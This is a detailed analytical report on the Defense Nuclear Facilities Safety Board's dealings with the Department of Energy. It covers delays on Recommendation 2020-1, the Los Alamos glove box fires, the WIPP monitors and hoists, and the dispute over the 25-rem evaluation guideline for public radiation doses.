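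There is no clear record that the Board has ever used the emergency route. It did not in 2019, when it warned that an accident at the Savannah River tritium facilities could cause radiation sickness or death in a significant number of people. DOE (2020) records that the Secretary, not the President, made the final decision on that recommendation. The Board may have judged such an accident too unlikely to count as a severe threat. The emergency route requires a finding by the Board, so one member's judgment may not be enough to invoke it.

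### Recommendation 2020-1: the draft and the first answer

One recommendation went through almost every step of the ordinary procedure. It began as an objection to the Department's plans for Part 830, the regulation that requires each facility to have an approved safety basis. In August 2017 Dan Brouillette, then Deputy Secretary, ordered a rewrite as part of a government-wide effort to reduce regulation. The Department published the proposed changes a year later.

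Two of the proposed changes mattered most to the Board. The Department wanted to remove the definitions of its three hazard categories from the regulation. The categories sort facilities by whether an accident could seriously affect the public, workers elsewhere on the site or only workers close by, and they determine whether and how strictly the safety basis rules apply. The Department also wanted to stop approving the updated safety analysis that each contractor submitted every year. In his memorandum, Brouillette called the annual cycle arbitrary and pointed out that reviewing a complex facility could take months and run into the next update.

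The Board agreed that the regulation needed updating and that some sites struggled with the annual cycle. But the Department had not found out why, and the Board feared that without regular approval, risks would build up unnoticed in old buildings. Overdue maintenance on the Department's operating facilities had grown by 25 percent between 2013 and 2017, to $5.9 billion. The Board also objected that the Department could change the definitions without public notice and comment once they were removed from the regulation. It wanted stricter rules than the existing ones, because much of the detail on how contractors should keep within a safety basis was optional guidance.

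The Board sent its draft on October 16, 2019. The Department asked for 60 extra days to comment, and the Board gave it 30, as it usually did. In comments dated one day after the new deadline, the Department denied that its proposal would weaken safety and argued that its rules already applied in full to old buildings. But it declined to discuss the parts of the draft about rewriting the regulation, because it expected the Board to publish the correspondence and did not want to disclose how it was handling those issues before the regulation was final. The prospect of publicity, on which the Board relies for its influence, therefore prevented any argument on the central question at the draft stage.

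The Board issued the recommendation on February 21, 2020, and published it three weeks later. The Department asked for a 45-day extension on the last day of its 45-day response period, and the Board agreed the next day. DOE's *Recommendation 2020-1, Nuclear Safety Requirements*, a dated list of the correspondence, shows that the Department responded on June 11, the day the extension ran out. The Department rejected eight of the 11 elements, according to Exchange Monitor's *Energy Dept. Changes to Main Nuke Safety Management Reg in 'Draft Final'*. DOE's *Department of Energy Response to DNFSB Recommendation 2020-1, Nuclear Safety Requirements* (2020) accepted the other three only in part. Brouillette, who was by then Secretary and had ordered the rewrite to which the Board objected, signed the response.

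The Board wrote to the Department about this response on September 25, 2020, but had not formally reaffirmed or revised its recommendation when the Department issued the final regulation on October 19. The procedure does not require the Department to wait for the Board before taking an action the Board advises against.

### Acceptance without agreement

The Board reaffirmed and revised its recommendation on June 1, 2021, almost a year after the rejection. By then the new regulation had ended the Department's annual approvals, so the Board no longer asked to keep them. Instead, it asked for "timely periodic" reviews and an independent study of why the annual system had failed. The revised version had 13 elements.

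A new administration had taken office, and Jennifer Granholm was now Secretary. Her final decision was due on July 1. On August 2 she wrote to the Board that she needed more time, although the law allows no extension at this step. She accepted the recommendation on September 8, but maintained in her acceptance letter that the existing rules already provided adequate protection.

Granholm's acceptance committed the Department to less than the Board had asked for. Three elements called for changes to Part 830, but she promised only to study whether to propose any. She correctly noted that she could not promise the result in advance, because federal law requires an agency to consider public comments before it finalizes a regulation. Other reservations had less to do with law. For example, the Board had asked for a review of lower-hazard facilities to confirm that the Department had categorized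 them correctly. The Department accepted this element but argued that the evidence did not justify such a review, and offered to evaluate its rules instead.

DNFSB (2021) acknowledged the acceptance but told Granholm that some of the responses "do not fully embrace" what the Board had recommended. The Board could do little more, because only a rejection sends a recommendation back for a second decision. A Secretary can therefore accept everything in name, promise studies, and end the formal dispute without publishing a refusal.

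The plan was also late. The Department published the final decision 72 days after Granholm signed it, which pushed back the plan's deadline because the 90 days run from publication. Granholm then took the 45-day extension. DOE delivered its *Implementation Plan for Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Recommendation 2020-1* (2022) on June 27, 2022, 85 days after the extended deadline. The Board replied that August that the plan was consistent with what Granholm had accepted.

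| Step | Longest fixed time in law (days) | Time taken for 2020-1 (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Department comments on the draft | 30, plus any extension | 62 |
| Board finishes and publishes the recommendation | No fixed limit | 87 |
| Secretary answers | 90 | 90 |
| Board reaffirms or revises | No limit | 355 |
| Secretary makes a final decision | 30 | 99 |
| Department publishes the decision | No limit | 72 |
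| Secretary sends the implementation plan | 135 | 220 |
| Total from draft to plan | 285, plus the steps without limits | 985 |

The Department exceeded the law's time limits on the final decision and the plan by a total of 154 days. The Board met its legal deadlines but accounted for far more of the delay, taking 442 days to finish, publish and reconsider its recommendation. It had reasons to take its time after the rejection, since the regulation was changing and Board staff were reviewing the Department's standard on hazard categories. But the Department put the new regulation into force while the Board was still reconsidering.

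### What the Department delivered

The plan contained 17 milestones, the last due in December 2025, almost two and a half years after the one-year limit. The Department told Congress in its *Department of Energy Activities Relating to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2023) that it would finish by the end of fiscal year 2025, in September, although its plan ran to December.

By June 2024 the Department had completed 11 milestones, most of them not far from their target dates. They consisted of reviews, analyses, approvals to begin drafting and first steps to follow up on the findings. None required the Department to issue a new or revised safety requirement. That work lay in the other six, and three of those fell due first:

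- a new nuclear safety order, Order 421.1, to turn optional guidance on safety bases into requirements that the Department could write into contracts (due December 27, 2024);
- a revision of Standard 1104, which governs how officials review and approve a safety basis (due the same day);
- a revision of Standard 1027, which contractors use to put facilities into hazard categories (due June 8, 2025).

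The remaining three, which depended on these, were a proposal to write the hazard standard into Part 830, a check on facilities that contractors had categorized under older versions of the standard, and the promised study of further changes to the regulation.

Work on the new order was well advanced, and experts from industry, the Department and the Board had helped to draft it. In a letter dated December 18, 2024, the Department told the Board that the order and Standard 1104 would be late. In May 2025 it wrote that it could not give a new date for any of the three documents until it better understood the effects of recent and upcoming changes within the Department. Lee told Congress in January 2026 that the Department could have proposed a revised plan but had not.

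In a May 2026 report to Congress, the Department said it had paused all work on standards and directives "to address Executive Orders," and that the pause had also delayed part of its work on the Los Alamos transport recommendation. The law lets a Secretary abandon accepted work on two grounds, and addressing Executive Orders is not one of them. The report also gave no completion date for Recommendation 2020-1, although the law requires one when a plan takes longer than a year.

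On July 10, 2026, DNFSB (2026) told Congress that the work on 2020-1 was still overdue and that the Secretary had not replied about it. The Board now counted the lack of a reply as a constructive denial, its term for leaving a request unanswered so long that it amounts to a refusal. The new safety order was more than 18 months late. More than six years after the Board issued its recommendation, the Department had not issued any of the three documents meant to put the Board's main demands into effect, although it had accepted every element of the revised version.

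## The Board's other powers, from binding report demands to public inspection reports

Most of the Board's work never leads to a recommendation. It issued its most recent one in January 2024, while its inspectors at Los Alamos write a report every week. The Board demands information from the Secretary, stations staff at the sites, reviews the designs of new buildings and investigates accidents and complaints. It can also hold hearings and issue subpoenas. None of these powers lets it order a repair, and only refusal to comply with a subpoena can be punished.

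Much of the Board's influence may nevertheless come from this work. It reaches plant managers early, when a fault is cheaper to fix, and the Secretary does not have to admit a failing in public. But the influence is hard to measure, because when a contractor repairs a fault within a week of an inspector pointing it out, nobody has to record who prompted the repair. Most of the known cases come from the Board's own reports, and in many of them the Department agreed only to study or explain something.

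### Reporting requirements

The statute allows the Board to set reporting requirements that "shall be binding upon the Secretary." The Board chooses the subject and the deadline. It can require a single report, a briefing or the same information every year, and the Secretary cannot withhold information on the grounds that it is classified. But the duty covers only information, so a Secretary who reports a broken sprinkler system has complied even if the system is not repaired.

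The Board has used this power to keep pursuing an issue after the Secretary rejected its recommendation. That recommendation, made in 2019, was for better protection against accidents at the Savannah River tritium facilities. In October 2023 the Board required an annual report and briefing on the Department's progress in upgrading safety systems there and in protecting nearby workers from large doses of tritium in an accident, such as a fire after an earthquake. In January 2022 the Board also required annual figures on how well the Department's sites prevent accidental chain reactions.

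Both reports were due in early 2026. In July, DNFSB told Congress that the Department had sent neither. In the first half of the year, the Department responded to three reporting requirements and missed five new ones without explanation. The statute sets no penalty for missing a reporting requirement, so these requirements bind the Department only weakly, much like the Secretary's deadlines for answering a recommendation.

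### Design reviews and letters about equipment

The Board must review the design of each new facility and monitor its construction. Because it cannot delay the work, it has the most influence while engineers can still change the design cheaply.

The Board raised one such design problem at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, the underground repository in New Mexico. In February 2014 a truck caught fire underground, and nine days later a radiation release contaminated 17 employees working above ground, according to Insurance Journal (2014). The Department later designed a new ventilation system, with monitors that continuously check the air for radioactivity. On May 15, 2024, the Board sent the Department a letter questioning whether the monitors would work in air full of soot and salt particles, which a fire in a salt mine could easily produce. The design was already final by then, according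 to the Carlsbad Current-Argus article *‘Near miss’ incident reported at nuclear waste site near Carlsbad* (2024).

The Board asked for a report and a briefing. In July the Department extended its own deadline by 60 days, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Wrap up* (2024). The Department's local office briefed the Board on September 9, according to a Board staff engineer's report, Brown (2024), *Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) Report for September 2024*. In November the Department promised to collect data on how salt and other conditions affect the monitors. The contractor gave the Board's staff a preliminary test plan in March 2026, according to DNFSB's *Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026). The Board obtained a commitment to test the monitors without issuing a recommendation, but it waited 22 months for even a draft plan to find out whether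 its concern was justified.

The Board also writes about old equipment. In the same September 2024 report, Brown noted that the supplier of one of the repository's hoists considered the hoist safe to use but had found some of its bearings highly worn. In June 2025 the Board wrote to the Department about the reliability of the shafts and hoists that would carry workers out in an emergency. Department officials briefed the Board that September, according to DNFSB's *Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP) Report for September 2025* (2025).

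In 2026, problems with two aging hoists and other equipment stopped mining and waste disposal at the plant for nearly two months, according to ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP resumes operations after hoist failures as DOE, New Mexico talk* (2026). It is unclear whether these were the hoists that had worried the Board. If they were, the Board had identified the weakness about a year earlier, but its letter and the briefing did not prevent the breakdown.

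### Resident inspectors and the Los Alamos fires

The Board may station staff at any defense nuclear facility. These resident inspectors walk through buildings, watch work and emergency responses, and question workers and managers. They cannot stop a job or instruct contractors, but they can raise a concern with managers immediately and describe it in a weekly report. The waste repository instead has an assigned engineer, who follows the site through meetings and visits and writes a monthly report.

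The inspectors' most important findings of 2026 concerned fires in glove boxes at the Los Alamos plutonium facility. A glove box is a sealed cabinet with built-in gloves that let workers handle plutonium without touching or inhaling it. On June 15, workers were using a furnace inside one to test heating a resin for recovering americium, another radioactive metal. The resin was clean, and they had a permit to leave the furnace unattended. When they came back, they smelled something odd and then saw smoke and flames. They shut down the furnace and set off the alarm, and the fire burned itself out.

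A resident inspector watched the response from the facility's command post. Nobody was hurt and no contamination spread, according to DNFSB's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026). Nobody could explain the fire, since the furnace's program should have kept the resin well below its ignition temperature.

The following week the inspectors told the site's managers that this was the fourth preventable glove box fire since January 2023. Nuclear News' *Fire in glovebox at LANL plutonium facility sparks safety discussion* (2026) compiled details of the earlier ones from the Board's weekly reports.

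| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 9, 2023 | A disk of grit paper caught fire while workers moved it between glove boxes |
| November 6, 2023 | Old material flashed and burned while workers were pulverizing it |
| March 27, 2025 | A saw blade sparked and caught fire while workers were cutting samples |
| June 15, 2026 | Resin burned in an unattended furnace |

Each fire looked minor, but together they exposed a flaw in the facility's fire protection. Most of its glove boxes lack the automatic fire suppression that the Department's standards specify. Around 2017 the site's managers approved an alternative in which specialists would evaluate the fire hazards of the work in detail and the site would build the resulting precautions into its equipment and procedures.

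The inspectors wrote in DNFSB's next *Los Alamos National Laboratory Resident Inspectors Activity Report* (2026) that in three of the four cases, including the latest, the work had changed and nobody had evaluated the new hazards. The evaluations were the justification for doing without automatic suppression, so skipping them undermines the arrangement.

Like the inspectors, NNSA's local field office noticed weak evaluations. By March 2026 it had refused to endorse a recent one for a glove box, citing poor identification and analysis of hazards, Nuclear News reported. But in late May the office was only about 75 percent staffed and expected to lose several more people, many of them involved in overseeing the contractor's safety, according to DNFSB's Los Alamos activity report for May 29 (2026). The analysis that determined how many people the office needed also did not account for the faster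 pace of work at the site.

In July 2025 the Board had required the Department to brief it twice a year on changes in the Department's workforce. Lee told Congress in January 2026 that the Department had not responded, and it still had not by July. The inspectors had learned of such changes in one office, while the Secretary had failed to report them for the Department as a whole. Inspectors are therefore useful when formal demands fail, though they see only the site where they work.

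### The Pantex investigation

The Board must investigate any event or practice at a defense nuclear facility that it decides has harmed, or may harm, public health and safety. It tries to find out what happened, whether the Department is following its own standards, and whether other sites have the same problem.

The Board's latest known investigation began with workers' complaints about quality checks in the manufacture of components that keep nuclear explosives safe while technicians at Pantex assemble, take apart and refurbish them. The Board sent the Department the results on October 17, 2025, one day before Summers's departure left the Board with a single member. It identified 19 opportunities to improve safety and gave priority to the five that would do the most to ensure that the care taken in making, buying and installing the components matched their importance to safety.

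The Department does not have to act on any of the 19. A recommendation would at least have required the Secretary to answer, but the Board had no time for the 30-day draft stage because Summers was about to leave.

Instead, the Board required a report and briefing by April 15, 2026. The Department missed that date, and the Board still listed the response as overdue in July. The investigation let workers take their concerns outside both their employer and the Department, but the Department has given no public answer showing whether it has fixed anything as a result.

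### Hearings and subpoenas

At a hearing, the Board can take testimony under oath or gather public comments on a recommendation and on the Secretary's response. At a public hearing, officials have to explain themselves in front of reporters and people who live near the sites, though the hearing cannot settle a dispute.

The Board may issue subpoenas requiring witnesses to testify or produce evidence. If someone refuses, the Board can ask a federal court to order them to comply, and the court can punish disobedience as contempt. None of the Board's other powers carries such a penalty.

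It is unclear whether the Board has ever subpoenaed the Department or its contractors, but it may seldom have had reason to. The Board told Congress in July 2026 that both had cooperated fully for most of the past three decades, and that it had worked directly with the Secretary in the rare disputes over access.

A subpoena would probably work better against a contractor than against the Secretary. The Justice Department normally represents federal agencies in court, and its head answers to the same President as the Secretary, so the Board might struggle to get a case against the Secretary before a judge. It has also been unclear since October 2025 whether anyone can sign a subpoena, because by law only the chair or a member the chair designates can do so, and the Board may not have a chair.

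### Who reads the inspection reports

The Board has no authority over the people who run the plants, so it relies partly on outsiders to put pressure on them. Its recommendations appear in the Federal Register, where they reach mainly specialists. Its annual report to Congress must list the outstanding safety problems at the Department's sites. The public can also read the inspectors' weekly reports, usually a page long, on what happens inside the plants.

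Many of the entries cover routine work. DNFSB's *Los Alamos Activity Report for the Week Ending March 20, 2026* (2026) describes workers returning an empty container to a storage area and using the job to train colleagues. Others record small failures that a contractor would be unlikely to announce. In June 2026 the Los Alamos inspectors reported that nuclear material had sat in nonstandard containers outside the glove boxes for several years. They also reported that a crew had set out to replace valves on the plutonium facility's fire water system without all the right fittings, and that a backup route for treating tritium waste had been out of service for about a year.

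Local newspapers base stories on these reports. Mencinger (2026) drew on one in the Santa Fe New Mexican story *Workers contaminated at Los Alamos National Laboratory as glovebox window removed* to describe how workers saw smoke rising from a glove box. The fire department found an overheated electromagnet, and about 250 workers had to leave that wing of the building. The Albuquerque Journal covered the glove box fires in Horwath (2026), *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos*. Nuclear engineers read the reports too, since Nuclear News is the magazine of their professional society.

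The reports also let journalists track recurring problems. In June 2018, Insurance Journal (2018) found that the Board had described at least six contamination events at Los Alamos since January. The Board itself had noted that one of them, involving pipefitters, resembled an event the previous September.

Politicians ask the Board for independent advice. After the accidents at the waste repository in 2014, New Mexico's two senators put questions to Peter Winokur, then the Board's chairman. Winokur replied that the truck fire had been preventable. He also said that a poor initial response to the radiation release had left workers with more internal contamination than necessary, though the amount was still minor.

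In September 2026 a bipartisan committee of New Mexico's legislature voted unanimously to send letters to the Secretary and the President. The committee warned that weaker safety requirements and the obstruction of independent oversight had created an "urgent threat," according to nuclear-news' *New Mexico lawmakers warn of ‘urgent threat’ over federal nuclear oversight shortfalls* (2026).

All this is good evidence that people outside the Department pay attention to the Board, but there is much less evidence that their attention leads to repairs. A 2024 staff report on the waste repository offers slightly stronger evidence of such a link. According to the Carlsbad Current-Argus, the report stated that serious incidents had continued after a pause in work that April to address safety, and that Department officials were considering a formal complaint to the contractor. Once the newspaper had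 printed this, officials could not drop the matter unnoticed, although that does not show that they followed through.

### What the Board may not publish

The Board can demand classified information but cannot publish it. In 2019 Congress also barred the Board from disclosing information from the Department that is "otherwise protected from disclosure by law, including deliberative process information." Deliberative process information means drafts and internal advice that precede an agency's decision.

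Officials have a reasonable case for this restriction, since they may be less frank with the Board if their early thinking could become public. But the Board often has its best chance to influence a decision before the Department makes it, when the restriction may prevent the Board from telling the public what it has seen. The clause also does not specify who decides whether a document is deliberative. If the Department applies the label broadly, the Board must either keep quiet or risk breaking the law.

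The Department already had considerable control over what the Board could publish. In December 2001, a few months after the September 11 attacks, the Board sent its public collection of technical documents back to the Department for security checks, including weekly reports already cleared for release. DNFSB (2001) explained that the documents might now help the country's enemies and that the Atomic Energy Act made the Secretary responsible for deciding. The Board kept posting a log of new documents and promised to supply the documents on request where appropriate.

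### The suspension of routine reports in 2026

In July 2026 the Board stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports, its monthly site reports and other technical documents. In a notice on its website, the Board said the pause would last "while the board works with DOE on the document sensitivity review process," according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. The notice appeared beside a link to the Board's July report to Congress, in which the Board accused the Department of withholding information.

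The notice did not explain what the Department considered sensitive or how long the review would take. The law gave the Board little protection, because it requires the Board to publish its recommendations, apart from restricted information, but only permits it to issue other unclassified reports. Inspectors could still raise problems with site managers, but the suspension removed the pressure from outside readers at a time when the Board could not issue recommendations and the Department was leaving many of its demands unanswered.

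At the end of July, the newest weekly report available from the Los Alamos laboratory was the one for June 26, in which the inspectors described the pattern of glove box fires. The laboratory had not yet released an explanation for the latest fire, and the public could no longer follow the inquiry week by week.

At least one later report has reached the press. On October 23, ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced two ‘near misses’ in August, DNFSB says* (2026) described two narrowly avoided accidents at the waste repository, citing a staff report from September. But the Board does not appear to have announced an end to the suspension, and it is unclear whether it has resumed regular publication.

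## What "adequate protection" means, and the recommendations refused over it

Congress never defined "adequate protection," the standard every Board recommendation must serve. The Board and the Department can therefore agree on how badly an accident could hurt people and still disagree about whether a building is safe enough to operate. They have argued about this since 2009, first over the plutonium building at Los Alamos and later over the tritium facilities at Savannah River.

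In January 2012 the National Nuclear Security Administration (2012) explained to the Board in detail how it applies the phrase "adequate protection." NNSA considers protection adequate when operations are "consistent with safe operation of a nuclear facility" and involve "no undue risk." The first condition only restates the question, and the second depends on the judgment of the responsible official, who may consider how necessary the work is, what repairs NNSA has planned, how well the contractor has performed and whether money is available. These factors are relevant to deciding whether to keep a plant open, but the definition lets production needs influence a judgment that should be about safety, since the country's need for plutonium doesn't change the harm done by a radiation dose.

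### How the Department puts a number on it

One part of the judgment does have a number, 25 rem, which the Department calls its evaluation guideline. A rem is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for how much harm each type of radiation does to the body. The Department added the guideline to Standard 3009, its guide to writing safety analyses, about five years after first issuing the standard in 1994. Analysts use the guideline in four steps.

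1. They choose a severe accident that the building should be able to withstand, such as an earthquake that starts a fire.
2. They calculate the dose to an imaginary person at the site boundary, using cautious assumptions and supposing that no safety equipment works. The person stays there for at least two hours, according to POGO's *Nuclear Weapons Lab Underestimates Risk of Radiation Leak, Study Finds*, an article by a watchdog group.
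3. If the result approaches 25 rem, the contractor must designate "safety class" controls, the category with the strictest requirements, to protect the public.
4. They repeat the calculation with those controls working.

In simplified form, the calculation for a plutonium fire is a chain of multiplications:

Dose = M × A × R × L × C

M is the amount of plutonium involved in the accident, A is the fraction that becomes airborne, and R is the fraction of the airborne material fine enough to breathe in. L is the fraction that leaks out of the building. C converts the leak into a dose, allowing for the weather, how fast people breathe and the type of plutonium. Because the factors are multiplied together, a tenfold error in any of them produces a tenfold error in the dose.

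### What 25 rem does to a person

A dose of 25 rem from inhaled plutonium would cause no immediate symptoms. The dose builds up slowly in the lungs, liver and bones, and is calculated over 50 years. The main danger is cancer. Environmental studies of Los Alamos put the added chance of a fatal cancer at 0.0012 per rem for doses above 20 rem, so 25 rem adds about 3 percentage points to the average American's 21 percent chance of dying of cancer. NNSA compares the dose to the 20 to 40 rem that people receive from natural sources over a lifetime.

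John Till, an engineer whose company estimates radiation doses, told the Santa Fe Reporter (2011) that 25 rem is more than workers may normally receive in a year, but that the chance of harm is "fairly small." The Department similarly treats 25 rem in Standard 3009 as a level without significant health effects, though it does not consider it an acceptable exposure for the public.

A dose of 2,500 rem from inhaled plutonium would probably not kill someone quickly, although Lobsenz, writing in the trade publication Defense Daily, called it lethal. Penetrating radiation received all at once would be lethal at that dose, since 350 to 500 rem kills about half the people exposed within a month. But doctors have no record of rapid illness from inhaled plutonium, even in workers whose intakes amounted to about 800 rem, and animal tests suggest that it takes about 80,000 rem to kill within a month.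 For someone outside the fence at Los Alamos, the danger is a greatly increased risk of cancer years later.

The guideline is a threshold for adding controls, not a legal limit on the dose. In Department of Energy (2010), Secretary Steven Chu described it as being "for selecting safety class controls." It works much like a limit for new buildings, because the Department has promised that they will all meet it. The problem is with old buildings, where the dose can stay above 25 rem even after the contractor has counted every control it has.

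### The Los Alamos plutonium building

In December 2008 NNSA approved the first major update in 12 years to the safety analysis for the Los Alamos plutonium facility, which dates from the 1970s. Analysts had found 20 accidents that could approach or exceed the 25-rem guideline if no controls worked. The controls brought all but one below the guideline. The exception was an earthquake followed by a fire across the whole main floor. If all the airborne plutonium escaped, the dose at the boundary would be 7,250 rem. The analysts assumed that the building's shell would let 40 percent escape, which would reduce the dose to 2,900 rem, or 116 times the guideline.

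NNSA's local office approved the analysis anyway, reasoning that such an earthquake would strike less than once in a thousand years and that improvements were on the way. The Board objected in Recommendation 2009-2, *Los Alamos National Laboratory Plutonium Facility Seismic Safety* (2009). NNSA's strategy relied on stronger stands for the most dangerous glove boxes, which would not be installed for years. Even with the new stands, a furnace could topple inside a glove box that stayed upright, and fires could start elsewhere in the building. The Board asked for immediate steps to reduce the dose and a strategy that would hold up in an earthquake. It favored ventilation that would keep running after the earthquake and pull contaminated air through filters.

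Chu accepted the recommendation in early 2010. The estimates then moved up and down for years.

| Date | Dose with no controls (rem) | Dose with controls (rem) | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2008 | 7,250 | 2,900 | Analysts treat 5 metric tons of plutonium as a single form |
| December 2009 | 473 | 189 | They divide 3 tons into six forms |
| June 2010 | 275 | 110 | They divide 2.6 tons into nine forms and assume one working furnace |
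| June 2011 | 2,100 | 2,100 | New earthquake data show that the building could partly collapse |
| October 2011, after roof repair | 278 | 143 | Crews have strengthened the roof |
| October 2011, new analysis | Not given | 23 | Analysts limit the fire to four rooms and the leak to 18 percent |
| June 2012, Board's estimate | Not given | Over 100 | The Board disputes the leak and the breathable fraction |
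| April 2024, draft analysis | 257 | About 7 | Analysts count on sprinklers surviving the earthquake |

The dose estimate fell from 2,900 to 189 rem because of new assumptions, not repairs. According to DOE, the 2008 analysis had in effect assumed 5 tons of molten plutonium, nearly 100 times as much as the building could melt at once. The Board had therefore based its warning on an unrealistic figure, but NNSA had approved that figure, and the more realistic one was still almost eight times the guideline.

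The Department could have quickly brought the dose close to 25 rem by stopping three kinds of work: melting plutonium, processing it in solutions and grinding one type into powder. These involved only 11 percent of the plutonium but accounted for 85 percent of the dose. The Department declined because it needed the work for national security, thought a major earthquake and fire unlikely, and expected that year's improvements to reduce the risk.

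Some of those improvements were substantial. Workers removed more than 11 tons of combustible material, installed fire-rated safes and added a switch to cut power to much of the equipment during an earthquake. When the new earthquake data revealed the danger of collapse in 2011, crews strengthened the roof within months.

The 23 rem estimate that followed left almost no room for error, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2012) found several errors. The analysts had assumed that 18 percent of the plutonium in a fire would leak out but only 5 percent of the plutonium in a spill, although the 18 percent figure came from a model of fires and spills together. Using 18 percent for both would raise the total dose by about 80 percent. They had also assumed that only 10 to 30 percent of a very fine plutonium powder, once airborne, was fine enough for people to breathe in. The Board's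 staff thought all of it was, which would multiply the total dose by 3.3. Together, the two corrections would raise the dose above 100 rem. The staff also found that some of the calculations behind the estimate had not been independently reviewed, although the laboratory's procedures required it.

The Board closed Recommendation 2009-2 in January 2017, although it still doubted that the building was suitable for long-term use. NNSA had told the Board in 2012 that earthquake-resistant sprinklers would cut the dose to 7 rem in fiscal year 2013, and upgraded ventilation would cut it to less than 1 rem in 2020. NNSA gave up on safety class ventilation in 2022 because of the extensive construction required. The 2024 draft analysis relies on the sprinklers to bring the dose down to about 7 rem, 11 years after NNSA had expected to reach that level.

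The Board told the Secretary that its staff had reviewed that draft and judged the overall set of controls adequate but doubted the calculation (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2025). The laboratory's model assumes that the sprinklers put out a fire with nearly perfect efficiency, whereas analysts usually assume that sprinklers only keep a fire from growing. The draft also sets no binding limit on the combustible material in each room. The laboratory's analysts replied that the sprinklers would still work with three times the expected fuel.

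A filter would be much easier to assess. At Savannah River's H-Canyon plant, analysts can credit a sand filter with removing 99.89 percent of the airborne radioactive material, while the Los Alamos estimate depends on which doors are open and how hot each room gets. If the 7 rem estimate were too low by a factor of three, the dose would still meet the guideline, but the Board's corrections in 2012 amounted to a factor of more than four.

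### Whether a rare accident can be an acceptable one

In its 2012 letter, NNSA argued that the boundary dose exaggerates the danger because it does not account for how unlikely the accident is. It used the worst case from June 2011, in which an earthquake causes a partial collapse and fire, with a boundary dose of 2,100 rem. The earthquake itself would probably kill more nearby residents than the plutonium. The average person living within ten miles would receive about 4 rem, which would raise that person's chance of dying of cancer from 21 percent to 21.25 percent. NNSA expected such an accident once in 5,000 years, or about a 1 in 70 chance in a lifetime. Allowing for those odds, it put the average resident's added risk at roughly twice that of dying in a cataclysmic storm.

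This is a good argument for keeping the building open for a few months while crews repair the roof, but a weaker one for leaving the dose above the guideline for years. The average understates the risk to the people closest to the fence. In typical weather, someone at the boundary would receive 350 rem, which by NNSA's own risk factors would triple their chance of dying of cancer.

The odds of an accident were also less certain than they seemed. In 2008 the local office judged that controls had made a floor-wide fire too unlikely to be credible, but less than three years later analysts learned that the building could collapse. One purpose of cautious dose calculations is to protect people from risks that analysts have not yet found.

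### Recommendation 2010-1: is the guideline a requirement?

NNSA's approval of the 2008 analysis had implications beyond Los Alamos. In March 2010 the Board wrote to the Department that such approvals implied "that exceeding the evaluation guideline is an acceptable outcome," as Lobsenz reported. The Department replied that it had not changed how it used Standard 3009 and had never written the standard as a list of requirements. The Board found this evasive and responded that October with Recommendation 2010-1, *Safety Analysis Requirements for Defining Adequate Protection for the Public* (2010).

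The Board based its argument on Part 830, the Department's main nuclear safety regulation, which names Standard 3009 as a "safe harbor," a method whose results a contractor can expect the Department to accept. The standard already contained the 25 rem guideline when the Department issued the regulation in 2001, so the Board concluded that the Department had meant to use the guideline to measure adequate protection. The Board argued that NNSA had drifted away from this by approving Los Alamos and, to a lesser extent, other facilities above 25 rem. It also argued that the Department could keep reinterpreting the guideline as long as it was only guidance, so it had to become a binding rule.

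Chu answered in February 2011. He agreed with the aim and accepted much of the detail, including clearer rules on which officials may approve a safety analysis. But he qualified or refused five points, and the Board reaffirmed its recommendation in a letter on April 27 (Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, 2011).

| What the Board asked for | Chu's answer | The Board's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that safety class equipment must keep boundary doses from approaching 25 rem | Yes for new facilities; "normally" for existing ones | Make this a requirement, with a set process for exceptions |
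| Plan how to bring the remaining facilities below 25 rem | Their protection is already adequate | Have officials responsible for the mission review each case formally |
| Set criteria for how far safety class controls must cut the dose or prevent the accident | Refused, because it would prejudge a revision of the standard | The Department may propose and justify its own criteria |
| Write the standard into Part 830 | Refused to commit to this wording | Other amendments might do |
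| Set criteria for quantifying the risk of continued operation | Refused, because this implied a numerical risk assessment | A numerical assessment is not necessary, but clear criteria are |

The Board made concessions on the last three points and explained the others more flexibly. Chu conceded less in *DOE Final Decision in Response to Recommendation 2010-1* (2011), which he signed in May and the Department of Energy published on June 28. He maintained that his February answers still stood, but he welcomed the Board's clarifications and promised a plan that would meet both agencies' safety aims.

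The Department had the better reading of the existing rules. A safe harbor is one accepted way to comply, and Chu was right that contractors could use others. The Board acknowledged that the standard, as first issued, contained no requirements.

The Board was more convincing about what NNSA had done and what the rules should be. Chu insisted that the Department had not changed its interpretation. If so, an approval at 116 times the guideline had always been possible, and the guideline had never guaranteed the public much protection. According to the Santa Fe Reporter, the Board's chairman, Peter Winokur, said at a meeting in late 2011 that a facility at Savannah River, like the one at Los Alamos, exceeded the guideline in some hypothetical accidents.

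The Board and the Department were closer to agreement than they appeared in their letters. For buildings above 25 rem, the Board wanted plans to fix them "within a reasonable timeframe" and approval from an official senior enough to control the repair money. It never asked the Department to close them all. At Los Alamos, the local site manager had given the approval.

The Board largely succeeded on this narrower question. The Department rewrote Standard 3009 in 2014 and also revised its standard for reviewing safety analyses. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2016) called the new requirements "significantly improved" and closed the recommendation, although two facilities still exceeded the guideline. The Board settled for the revised standards without the amendment to Part 830, but returned to that regulation four years later in Recommendation 2020-1.

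### Recommendation 2019-2: workers inside the fence

The 25 rem guideline applies to a hypothetical person at the site boundary. It gives no direct protection to co-located workers, who are on the site but outside the building where an accident happens. They may be about 100 meters away, where a radioactive cloud can give them a very high dose even if it thins out before it reaches the boundary.

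In June 2019 the Board issued Recommendation 2019-2, on the danger to workers from tritium releases at the Savannah River tritium facilities. It asked for stronger controls, better safety management programs and a better ability to respond to a large release. Tritium can harm people faster than plutonium. Tritiated water spreads through the whole body and delivers most of its dose within weeks, so a large intake can cause radiation sickness. That December, the Board reminded the Secretary of Energy that Department officials had confirmed at a public meeting that the calculated dose to workers exceeded 6,000 rem in some accidents.

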